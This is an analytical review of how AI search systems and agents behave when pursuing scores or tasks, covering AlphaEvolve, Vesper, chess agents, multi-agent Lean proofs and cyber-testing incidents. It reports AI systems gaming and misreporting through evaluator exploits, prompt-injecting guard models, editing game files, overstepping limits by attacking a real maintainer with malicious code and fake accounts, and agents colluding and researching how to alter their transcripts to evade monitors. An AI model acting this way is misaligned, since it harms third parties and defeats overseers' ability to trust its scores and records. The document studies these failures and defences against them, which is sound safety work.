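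In another test, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned the numbers in them with a standard optimization method. With only 24 evaluations each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best result from their entire run. Much of the later progress in these runs apparently came from adjusting numbers, which did not require a language model.

Still, AlphaEvolve has produced at least one result that surprised experts for reasons other than its score. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of mathematicians asked it to look for extreme values of a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, and it returned about 50 lines of code. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied the result and found that it contained enormous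 hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of cubes, which they had neither asked for nor expected. One of them said the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years. The discovery was partly the group's, because they had to interpret the code to find the hypercubes.

The evidence as a whole suggests that these systems mostly find new combinations of known ideas within a search space that people have chosen. They are therefore limited evidence about the more worrying kind of novelty, in which a system finds a course of action that its supervisors had never considered. But this constraint comes partly from the setup, and developers have a reason to keep widening the search space, because doing so improved results most in the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues.

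A search doesn't need original ideas to produce unintended behavior. Pelleriti and colleagues also studied programming contests, in which the systems received their scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decided the final ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the contest problems they attempted, meaning that their improvements on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Ordinary small edits were enough to cause this mild form of specification gaming.

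## How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring code

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well, but in some experiments the highest-scoring programs had not solved the problem, which is an example of specification gaming. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their study of 67 mathematical problems and call it a "cheating phenomenon". They trace it to evaluators that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it should have held everywhere, or that relied on answers from cheap language models.

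### An impossible score for triangle density

The clearest case concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined by an edge. Its triangle density is the share of groups of three points in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density a very large graph can have for each edge density ρ. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already solved it, so the researchers could test whether AlphaEvolve would rediscover the answer.

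Two simple graphs show what went wrong. The first has two equal groups of points, with an edge between every two points in different groups. Its edge density is 1/2, and it has no triangles. The second has three equal groups connected in the same way. Its edge density is 2/3, and its triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222, which is the probability that three random points fall in three different groups. Both graphs have the lowest triangle density possible for their edge density.

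For edge densities between 1/2 and 2/3, Razborov's formula for the minimum simplifies to

C(ρ) = (1 − s)(2 + s)² / 18, where s = √(4 − 6ρ).

Halfway between the two graphs, at ρ = 7/12, s is about 0.707 and the minimum is about 0.119. A straight line from the first graph (0 at density 1/2) to the second (0.222 at density 2/3) gives only 0.111 there. The true curve bulges above the line, and no graph corresponds to a point in the gap between them.

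The evaluator did not account for this bulge. AlphaEvolve had to submit 100 lists of numbers, each describing a graph. The evaluator calculated each graph's two densities, plotted the 100 results as points, connected neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area under the lines. A smaller area scored better. The researchers expected the points to lie along the true curve, but AlphaEvolve spaced them so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. With only the two graphs above, the measured area between densities 1/2 and 2/3 is 0.0185. The true minimum, which is the area under the curve, is 0.0194, so the score is about 5 percent too low.

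Every graph that AlphaEvolve submitted was real, and the evaluator measured each one's densities correctly. The only error was in the lines between the points. Georgiev and colleagues noticed it because the total area was smaller than the known optimum. On an unsolved problem, the same score might have passed for a new record.

The repair uses two facts about graphs. Removing edges never creates triangles, so if a graph has edge density ρ and triangle density t, the minimum triangle density at every lower edge density is at most t. Adding an edge to a graph with n vertices creates at most n − 2 triangles, which raises the triangle density by at most three times as much as the edge density. The minimum at a higher edge density ρ′ is therefore at most t + 3(ρ′ − ρ). The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each graph's point (ρ, t) and a line with slope 3 to the right, then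 measures the area under all of these lines.

With the same two graphs, the sloping line from the first gives 0.25 at density 7/12, and the horizontal line from the second gives 0.222. The evaluator uses the lower value, which is still far above the true minimum of 0.119. The area between the two graphs is now about 0.029, so leaving a gap makes the score worse, and AlphaEvolve can improve it only by submitting real graphs with densities in between. After this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

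### Polygons, cylinders and tiles

The researchers anticipated some other loopholes. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample, and the evaluator gave each polygon an error based on how far its vertices were from having four others at equal distances. A polygon could get a low error if some of its vertices were very close together, since their distances from a faraway vertex would be nearly equal. The evaluator therefore scaled every polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.01 multiplied the error by 10,000. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distances, but none with four.

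Another problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. But if the axes are almost parallel, they may come closest at a very distant point, where a program could exploit the computer's rounding errors. So the evaluator checked that all the contacts fell inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve found seven cylinders with a total error of around 10⁻²³, close enough for mathematicians to attempt a rigorous proof. With eight, which is probably impossible, the error never fell below 0.003.

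A loophole remained in the scoring of a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n-by-n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which is 45 tiles for n = 36, compared with 70 for an easy construction. The prompt specified a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. This was a mild case of specification gaming, since the score didn't reward a method that also worked for other sizes.

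A score can also be misleading when the solution is valid. In a problem about how quickly sets of numbers grow under addition and multiplication, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected growth rate when it worked with primes near a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that this advantage came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew. The problem was about the long-run rate, so the apparent improvement did not solve it.

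### Manipulating the models inside the evaluator

Two further experiments used language models in the evaluator. One was a logic puzzle in which three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only when asked about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the guards two yes-or-no questions and then opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

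Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should earn $110 every time by asking a guard how it would answer another question. A lying guard would lie about its own false answer, so the reply is true whichever guard gives it. But the models playing the guards could not reliably follow such convoluted questions, and the correct strategy averaged only $83.

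AlphaEvolve first tried to make the questions clearer, which raised the average to $94. In comments in its generated code, it identified the guard models as the main obstacle. It then proposed prompt injection, feeding a model text designed to override its instructions, and described this as attacking the simulation instead of playing within the rules of the puzzle. Successive versions pushed the guards to abandon their roles, and the average rose to $96, $98, $103 and then $110. By then the program was getting every guard to tell the truth, so it no longer had to solve the puzzle.

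If ordinary code had played the guards, the honest strategy would have scored $110 and manipulation would have gained nothing. The evaluator's mistakes created the $27 shortfall that made manipulation worthwhile.

In the other experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money. Each program could pay 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 units to question a language model that had access to the function. This model had instructions to answer simple questions but never reveal the complete function.

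Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the model sometimes stated the function in its reply, and the best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the function, but it still gave many wrong answers, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

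The evaluators used such weak models to save compute. Scoring a single program took 72 model calls in the guards puzzle and hundreds in the guessing game, and an evolutionary search scores a great many programs. The more programs a search tries, the less compute it can use to evaluate each one, and an evaluator that uses little compute is likely to have more flaws for the search to find.

### How often programs gamed their scores

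The evidence on how often AlphaEvolve exploits its scoring code is patchy. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It calls gaming a "frequent failure pattern" but gives no rate. One participant said that when an experiment had seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

Another participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but it did not need to. Python gets a list's length by running code defined by the list's type, so a program that defines its own type of list can return whatever length scores best.

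*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), a paper that came out of that study, describes gaming in more detail. Geometers can remove singularities, such as sharp points and self-crossings, from a shape by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for one in a simplified version of an unsolved case. In the first few runs, some functions gamed the score by using signals that only tracked the passage of time, such as the number of by-products created so far. A function that subtracts 1 at every step will always fall, whether or not the shape is getting simpler.

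Separating loopholes from useful clues took mathematical judgment. Bérczi's final functions still use information about the by-products present at the current point, because established methods rely on similar information.

AlphaEvolve also gamed its score in AI safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used it to design better probes of a model's internal activity and reported "(unintentional) reward hacking". Building a sound search environment took considerable work, and the evolved probes improved less on the final tests than their search scores had suggested.

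*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports how often a similar system, Vesper, produced programs that exploited its evaluator. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A separate language model read each program and flagged any that exploited the evaluator. When a stronger model wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged about 17 percent of them in one setup and 8 percent in another. It flagged none of the programs written by a weaker model.

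Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game their evaluators more. They tested two models on one task, with two runs of each setup. The weaker model also served as the reviewer, so the percentages depend on what it could recognize. But the runs without any review also support this conclusion, since the stronger model produced scores above 10 billion while the weaker model's best scores stayed within the plausible range.

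Some flaws had spread through the field because researchers reuse one another's evaluators. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (*AgentDiscover*, 2026) found several flaws in evaluators from earlier work while testing a system in which a coding agent directs the whole search. The table gives three examples, with the best score they report once the exploit was ruled out.

| Task | Exploit | Score with exploit | Best score without it |
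|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a signal | Return only two data points | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Rearrange a table so that a language model can process it faster | Discard the table and return one row many times | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Balance a workload that the program has not seen | Include answers copied from earlier test runs | 0.201 | 0.153 |

The exploit in the last row took more than one program. The system showed the agent whatever its programs printed, and every evaluation used the same workloads in the same order. Some programs printed their inputs, and later programs contained the answers. The agent also found that its programs could open the file with the hidden workloads. A filter that blocked certain keywords did not prevent this, because a program can build a file's name indirectly.

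The signal-processing evaluator had an even more basic flaw. It ran the submitted program in the same process that calculated the score, so a program could replace the function that measured accuracy with one that always returned a billion, or print its own score and exit.

### Selection and intent

A search can produce gaming without a language model that means to cheat. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw by accident. The chance that a run of 5,000 programs contains at least one exploit is

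1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

The evaluator then gives that program a high score, and the search builds on it. An exploit could spread quickly under Vesper's settings. Like FunSearch, Vesper divides its programs into islands. Each island holds at most five programs, and 70 percent of the time Vesper builds a new program from one in an island's top fifth. The top fifth of five is a single program, so one program with a false high score could be the starting point for about 70 percent of the new programs on its island. Vesper also regularly copies top programs to neighboring islands.

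The triangle case fits this explanation well. To make the task harder, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find 100 lists of numbers without telling it which problem it was solving. The language model therefore had little chance of identifying the straight lines as a mistake. It proposed changes, and the search kept those that reduced the area.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar case in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. The task was to decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator never checked that the number of items a program kept matched the limit, and the search found a program that benefited from this. Later, another program benefited in much the same way by changing code that was supposed to be locked. This was out of scope, but OpenEvolve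 did not enforce the lock for that kind of edit, and its standard prompt did not mention the lock.

In the guards puzzle, by contrast, the language model stated a plan. It distinguished between following the rules and attacking the simulation, then recommended the attack, so it did not find the manipulation by chance. This is evidence of intent in a limited sense. It does not show that the model had a lasting wish to deceive, since its task was to raise the score and it had tried honest wording first. Selection also played a part, because the search would have dropped the manipulative questions if they had scored lower than the honest ones.

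Telling a model not to cheat might discourage a planned exploit, but it can do little about one that the model does not recognize as cheating. Planning could also make exploits more frequent, because a model that understands an evaluator's weakness does not have to find an exploit by chance. That may be why the stronger model in Vesper gamed its evaluator more often, although Ishibashi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

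None of these exploits needed much originality. Prompt injection was already a well-known technique, and redefining a list's length uses an ordinary feature of Python. The exploits relate to output novelty because a search for record scores selects discoveries and exploits in the same way. Both appear as unexpectedly good results, and the search can distinguish them only through the evaluator.

### Why exact evaluators left less room

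An exact evaluator accepts only valid solutions and measures them correctly. FunSearch's cap sets and AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices came from tasks with exact evaluators. An approximate evaluator scores some outputs higher than they deserve. If any of those outputs scores higher than the best valid solution, a search that runs long enough will tend to find it.

An evaluator can prevent this without being perfectly accurate, as long as its errors never improve the program's score. The repaired triangle evaluator always overstates the area for a finite set of graphs, so no submission can beat the true optimum.

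Georgiev and colleagues took the same approach when AlphaEvolve looked for the largest object that could pass through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that certainly stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly less than their best estimate of 1.84 but more than the estimates of about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two best earlier designs.

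But requiring exact checks can restrict the search. In a problem about points and lines, ordinary computer arithmetic could not reliably determine whether a point lay exactly on a line, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts were fractions. This ruled out some arrangements that might have been better.

An exact score may also give the search too little guidance. If the evaluator for the cylinder problem had counted only the pairs that touched, an arrangement whose cylinders almost touched would have scored no better than one whose cylinders were far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a smooth score based on the distances between cylinders. But a smooth score gives credit for near misses, so the final answer still needs an exact check.

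Even an exact evaluator covers only the cases it tests. Bérczi required each ranking function to reach a new low at least once every five steps, and AlphaEvolve found one that did so on all 71 test shapes. GPT-5.2 Pro then found another shape on which it failed. Bérczi expanded the test set to 100 shapes, including that one, and within about four hours AlphaEvolve had found a function that passed every test. The evaluator counted the failures correctly each time, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the function works for the whole family of shapes, which is still a conjecture.

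### Reviewers, barriers and their limits

People who run these searches also try to catch exploits directly. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* used a critique agent, a language model that checked each planned experiment against a list of known loopholes. It caught many common problems before a run began, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. The study reports that it has limited evidence of how well such tools work. Participants also made short trial runs and closed the loopholes they found before starting a run that would last several days.

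Vesper's reviewer works later in the process, removing suspicious programs before the search can build on them. The review uses part of the budget. The weaker model produced no exploits for the reviewer to catch, and its best score was about 2.636 without review, compared with 2.627 and 2.612 in the two setups with review.

The benefit of review was also unclear with the stronger model. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the runs without review, the best remaining scores were as good as those from the reviewed runs or slightly better. A simple cutoff was enough to recover a good solution in this task. But choosing a cutoff requires a rough idea of the best possible score, which people often lack for an open problem. A cutoff set well above that score would also have missed a small exploit like the one in the triangle problem.

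A reviewer that catches most exploits may still not be enough. In the earlier example, a run of 5,000 programs contained about five accidental exploits. If a reviewer catches 95 percent of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 22 percent, and the search may then build on that exploit for the rest of the run.

Technical barriers can block whole classes of exploits without anyone having to spot each one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues run each submitted program separately from the evaluator and pass on only its proposed solution. They check that solution against the original task data, keep private files out of the program's reach, and no longer show the agent what its programs print. Bérczi calls each ranking function twice with the same input and requires the same output, which exposes functions that rely on randomness or on data saved from earlier calls.

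Barriers that protect the scoring process cannot correct a bad measure. In the signal-processing task, a program has to recover a clean signal from a noisy one, and the score rewards smoothness so strongly that the exact clean signal earns only 0.727. Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed the other flaws but kept this measure to keep their results comparable with earlier work. All five systems in their comparison then scored between 0.7286 and 0.7948, higher than the exact clean signal would have.

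## Agents with files, tools and networks, 2025 and 2026

AlphaZero could win at chess only by playing legal moves. For the 2025 study *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, the AI safety organization Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The models worked on a computer where they could also reach the game's files.

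According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, cheated in a substantial fraction of trials by editing the game state or other files. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason this way, tried similar workarounds only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not succeed.

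The result shows that AlphaZero's clean record depended largely on its closed action space, which allowed only legal moves. An engine calculates its reply from the position stored on the computer, so a player who can edit that position can make it a winning one without making a legal move. An exact rule for who has won doesn't prevent this, because the rule is applied to the edited position.

But the comparison with AlphaZero is not a controlled experiment. Language models are trained on text about files, computers and cheating, whereas AlphaZero would have produced only chess moves even on the same machine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same task, and without the hint they kept playing chess, so an open action space made the cheating possible but did not guarantee it.

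There are two reasonable objections to the setup. *Explanatory Engagement* notes that, unlike many ordinary tasks, it puts honesty and success in conflict. A model might also take the exercise for a hacking puzzle, since it has to beat a much stronger engine and can access the game's files. The hint encourages that interpretation, so it is hard to blame the two models that cheated only after receiving it. This second objection is weaker for the reasoning models, which cheated without a hint.

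In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. This makes it less likely that the chess result came from one odd experiment, although it was not a replication of the chess study.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Agents with files and tools also produced some of the major mathematical results of 2026, including a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It took months to verify, and his first version contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor (David Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Mathematicians can rule out such errors by writing a proof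 in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step down to the basic axioms.

In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete formal proof of the theorem. The company's model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Dozens of agents did the work, with some direction from a researcher. They used a platform called Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could see which parts were ready to work on. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. This behavior was unintended only in the sense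 that it was an error.

The 13 million lines of formal proof were new, but a search of the human record would have found the mathematical argument behind them. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, identifies the source as a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof.

In November Martin described a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and finished in 28.7 hours. They used about a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) as the first run, and their proof was one-seventh as long. But Anthropic had given them 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

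One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and edit files. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. They submitted proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. Anthropic otherwise let the agents organize themselves.

Agents in such a team could misbehave in many ways, such as by overwriting another agent's work or marking an unfinished task as finished. Anthropic therefore gave the machines no internet access and let them communicate only through a gateway to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterward.

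### What a proof checker certifies

A finished Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that the September proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. Both conditions matter because an agent could otherwise assume the theorem by adding an axiom, or skip the hard part by leaving a placeholder.

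People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Forgetting to require positive numbers would make the statement false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and adding a self-contradictory assumption would make it trivial to prove. But checking one statement and its definitions is much easier than checking millions of lines of proof, so the agents had little room to game the final result.

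However, the checker certifies only the theorem. Lean would have accepted the proof even if an agent had deleted a colleague's files or tried to break out of its virtual machine. A valid proof is about as probable whether or not the agents misbehaved, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about their conduct is close to 1. Misconduct that helped the team finish would make a valid proof slightly more likely.

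Records of what agents did are the only evidence about their conduct, and they cover only what the agents were able to do. The thousand agents could run commands and edit files, so their transcripts could provide much more evidence than AlphaZero's games. But the agents had no internet connection, so even transcripts free of misconduct would be little evidence of how they would have used one.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

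UK AISI provided such a connection when it tested Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in July 2026. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

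UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

The test conditions made this more likely. The institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute believes this pushed the models toward more creative and transgressive approaches. The chess-playing models were in a similar position, with almost no chance of winning by normal play. The testers had also assumed that a model with alignment training would not need to be told to avoid manipulating people.

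A natural defense of the model is that it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. During the test, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation by replaying the incident without any real connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue.

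With about four such edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So a simple mistake about who was real can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They call this a form of motivated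 reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

The attack was an out-of-scope action, but its cause is less clear. It was goal misgeneralization if training rewarded only acceptable ways of finishing tasks and the model learned to finish them by any means. If training sometimes rewarded unacceptable ways too, the model may have learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored task completion, but they lacked the information about the training process needed to test this.

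They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether other models would behave the same way. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
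| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out an attack, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

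Even that is not firm evidence of better values. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure might be different on a real network, because in 89 percent of its runs the model stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

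### Familiar tactics

Cyber Daily quotes UK AISI as saying the activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". It was new to the institute, which had not expected misconduct of that extent or severity from a model under test, but the tactics were old. People have long used false identities to put pressure on others, and they changed the position on a chessboard to avoid losing before computers existed. Manipulating people to get into a system is also familiar to security specialists, who call it social engineering.

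These tactics were surprising because a model used them without being told to, whereas AlphaGo's move 37 was surprising because human experts would hardly have considered the move itself. The testers could have written a rule against fake accounts before the test, but they left it out because they thought the model didn't need it. The misconduct in the chess study and the UK AISI test did not require novel outputs.

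Novelty was not sufficient for misconduct either, since AlphaGo, AlphaZero and FunSearch all produced new outputs without any known misconduct beyond errors. Access and goals better explain the difference between the cases. Mythos 5 could reach real people and was pursuing a goal it had no apparent legitimate way to achieve.

Four other incidents also show the importance of access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Without that connection, they could not have reached those systems.

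Access doesn't always lead to misconduct. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants and found no confirmed sabotage. A coding assistant can do a lot of damage, but it can usually finish its task without doing any. This suggests that misconduct becomes more likely when a model can't finish its task honestly, although the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate that cause.

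Inventiveness could still matter indirectly, by helping an agent get around practical obstacles to using an unoriginal tactic. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it met such an obstacle, for example when it couldn't create an account. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that fewer practical barriers may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether new misconduct would be noticed

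The known incidents may look familiar partly because people recognize familiar misconduct more easily. Suppose, for illustration, that agents commit ten acts of a familiar kind and ten of a new kind, and that investigators notice 80 percent of the familiar acts and 10 percent of the new ones. They would find about eight familiar acts and one new one. Familiar acts would then make up nearly 90 percent of the known cases but only half of the actual ones.

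Even familiar misconduct can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only after finding those transcripts in August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is good evidence that few similar break-ins remain undiscovered, but weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no sign of internet access, because the first scan would have filtered it out.

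OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not been designed to catch and had missed, so it paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

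Another OpenAI incident is the best candidate for misconduct that is new in kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

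The group's behavior was more novel than any single agent's tactics. Each element has a human parallel. Students collude in exams, for instance, much as the agents' projects were largely attempts to fool or tamper with the program that scored them. But it is hard to think of a human precedent for hundreds of supposedly separate workers finding one another and organizing like this within days. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of agents, warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to harmful results. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

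People discovered the message board, so new misconduct can sometimes be detected. But this case involved more than 70,000 messages and files and an attack on another company. A smaller or quieter scheme would have been harder to spot. METR also found that the agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, which are among the main records investigators use.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the tactic is old. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. In the July test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team first noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. Checking network traffic doesn't require recognizing the tactic or believing the model's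 explanation, but it works only for misconduct that leaves a trace on the network.

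## The debate over what these cases imply for more capable systems

Someone who finds the record from AlphaGo to AlphaEvolve reassuring could argue as follows:

1. These systems produced outputs that no person had produced.
2. Their behavior stayed within what their designers intended.
3. More capable systems will resemble them in the respects that matter.
4. So the ability to produce new outputs is, on its own, little reason to expect misbehavior from more capable systems.

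Few people would dispute premise 1, although one of AlphaEvolve's geometric constructions had mostly been published already. Premise 2 is partly false, and researchers disagree most about premise 3. Many of them were writing about slightly different questions, such as how fast AI will improve or whether natural selection is a good model of training, so applying their views to these cases takes an extra step.

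The conclusion is modest enough that even a pessimist could accept it. Gillen and Barnett, for example, worry about the unfamiliar situations that new plans create, not about novelty itself. If a premise were false, the argument would no longer support the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true.

### How clean the record is

Premise 2, that these systems behaved as intended, is most plausible for AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Their known faults were errors, but they had little opportunity for any other kind of fault. The premise is false for AlphaEvolve, which exploited flaws in its evaluators.

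A defender could reply that those exploits used familiar tricks, so novelty did not cause them. This supports the conclusion better than premise 2 did. But a defender who argues this way concedes that a search powerful enough to find new solutions will also find exploits if its evaluator rewards them.

The published record is also a biased sample. In 2017 a reader named Zvi complained, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, that negative results go unreported, so outsiders never learn what DeepMind tried without success. Announcements of discoveries are also biased even when nobody conceals anything, because when a program gets an impossible score, the researchers repair the evaluator, run the search again, and announce the valid result. A list of record-breaking discoveries could therefore contain no exploits even if most of the searches behind it had produced them.

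Safety researchers have the opposite bias, because their job is to look for failures. They set a model against a chess engine it cannot beat, or train an opponent to find a Go program's weaknesses. Tests that reveal no failure probably get less attention.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs. Its developer announces the 20 best valid results, none of which involved misbehavior. A safety team builds 100 scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior and sees it in 40. The published rates are 0 and 40 percent, and nobody could work out from them that the rate in ordinary runs is 5 percent.

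A count that covers every run in ordinary use would avoid both biases. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins came closer to this than most studies.

Selection bias matters less when the question is whether something can happen at all. AlphaEvolve's exploits disprove premise 2 as a general claim, regardless of how researchers found them. Selected successes could not establish the premise, however many there were.

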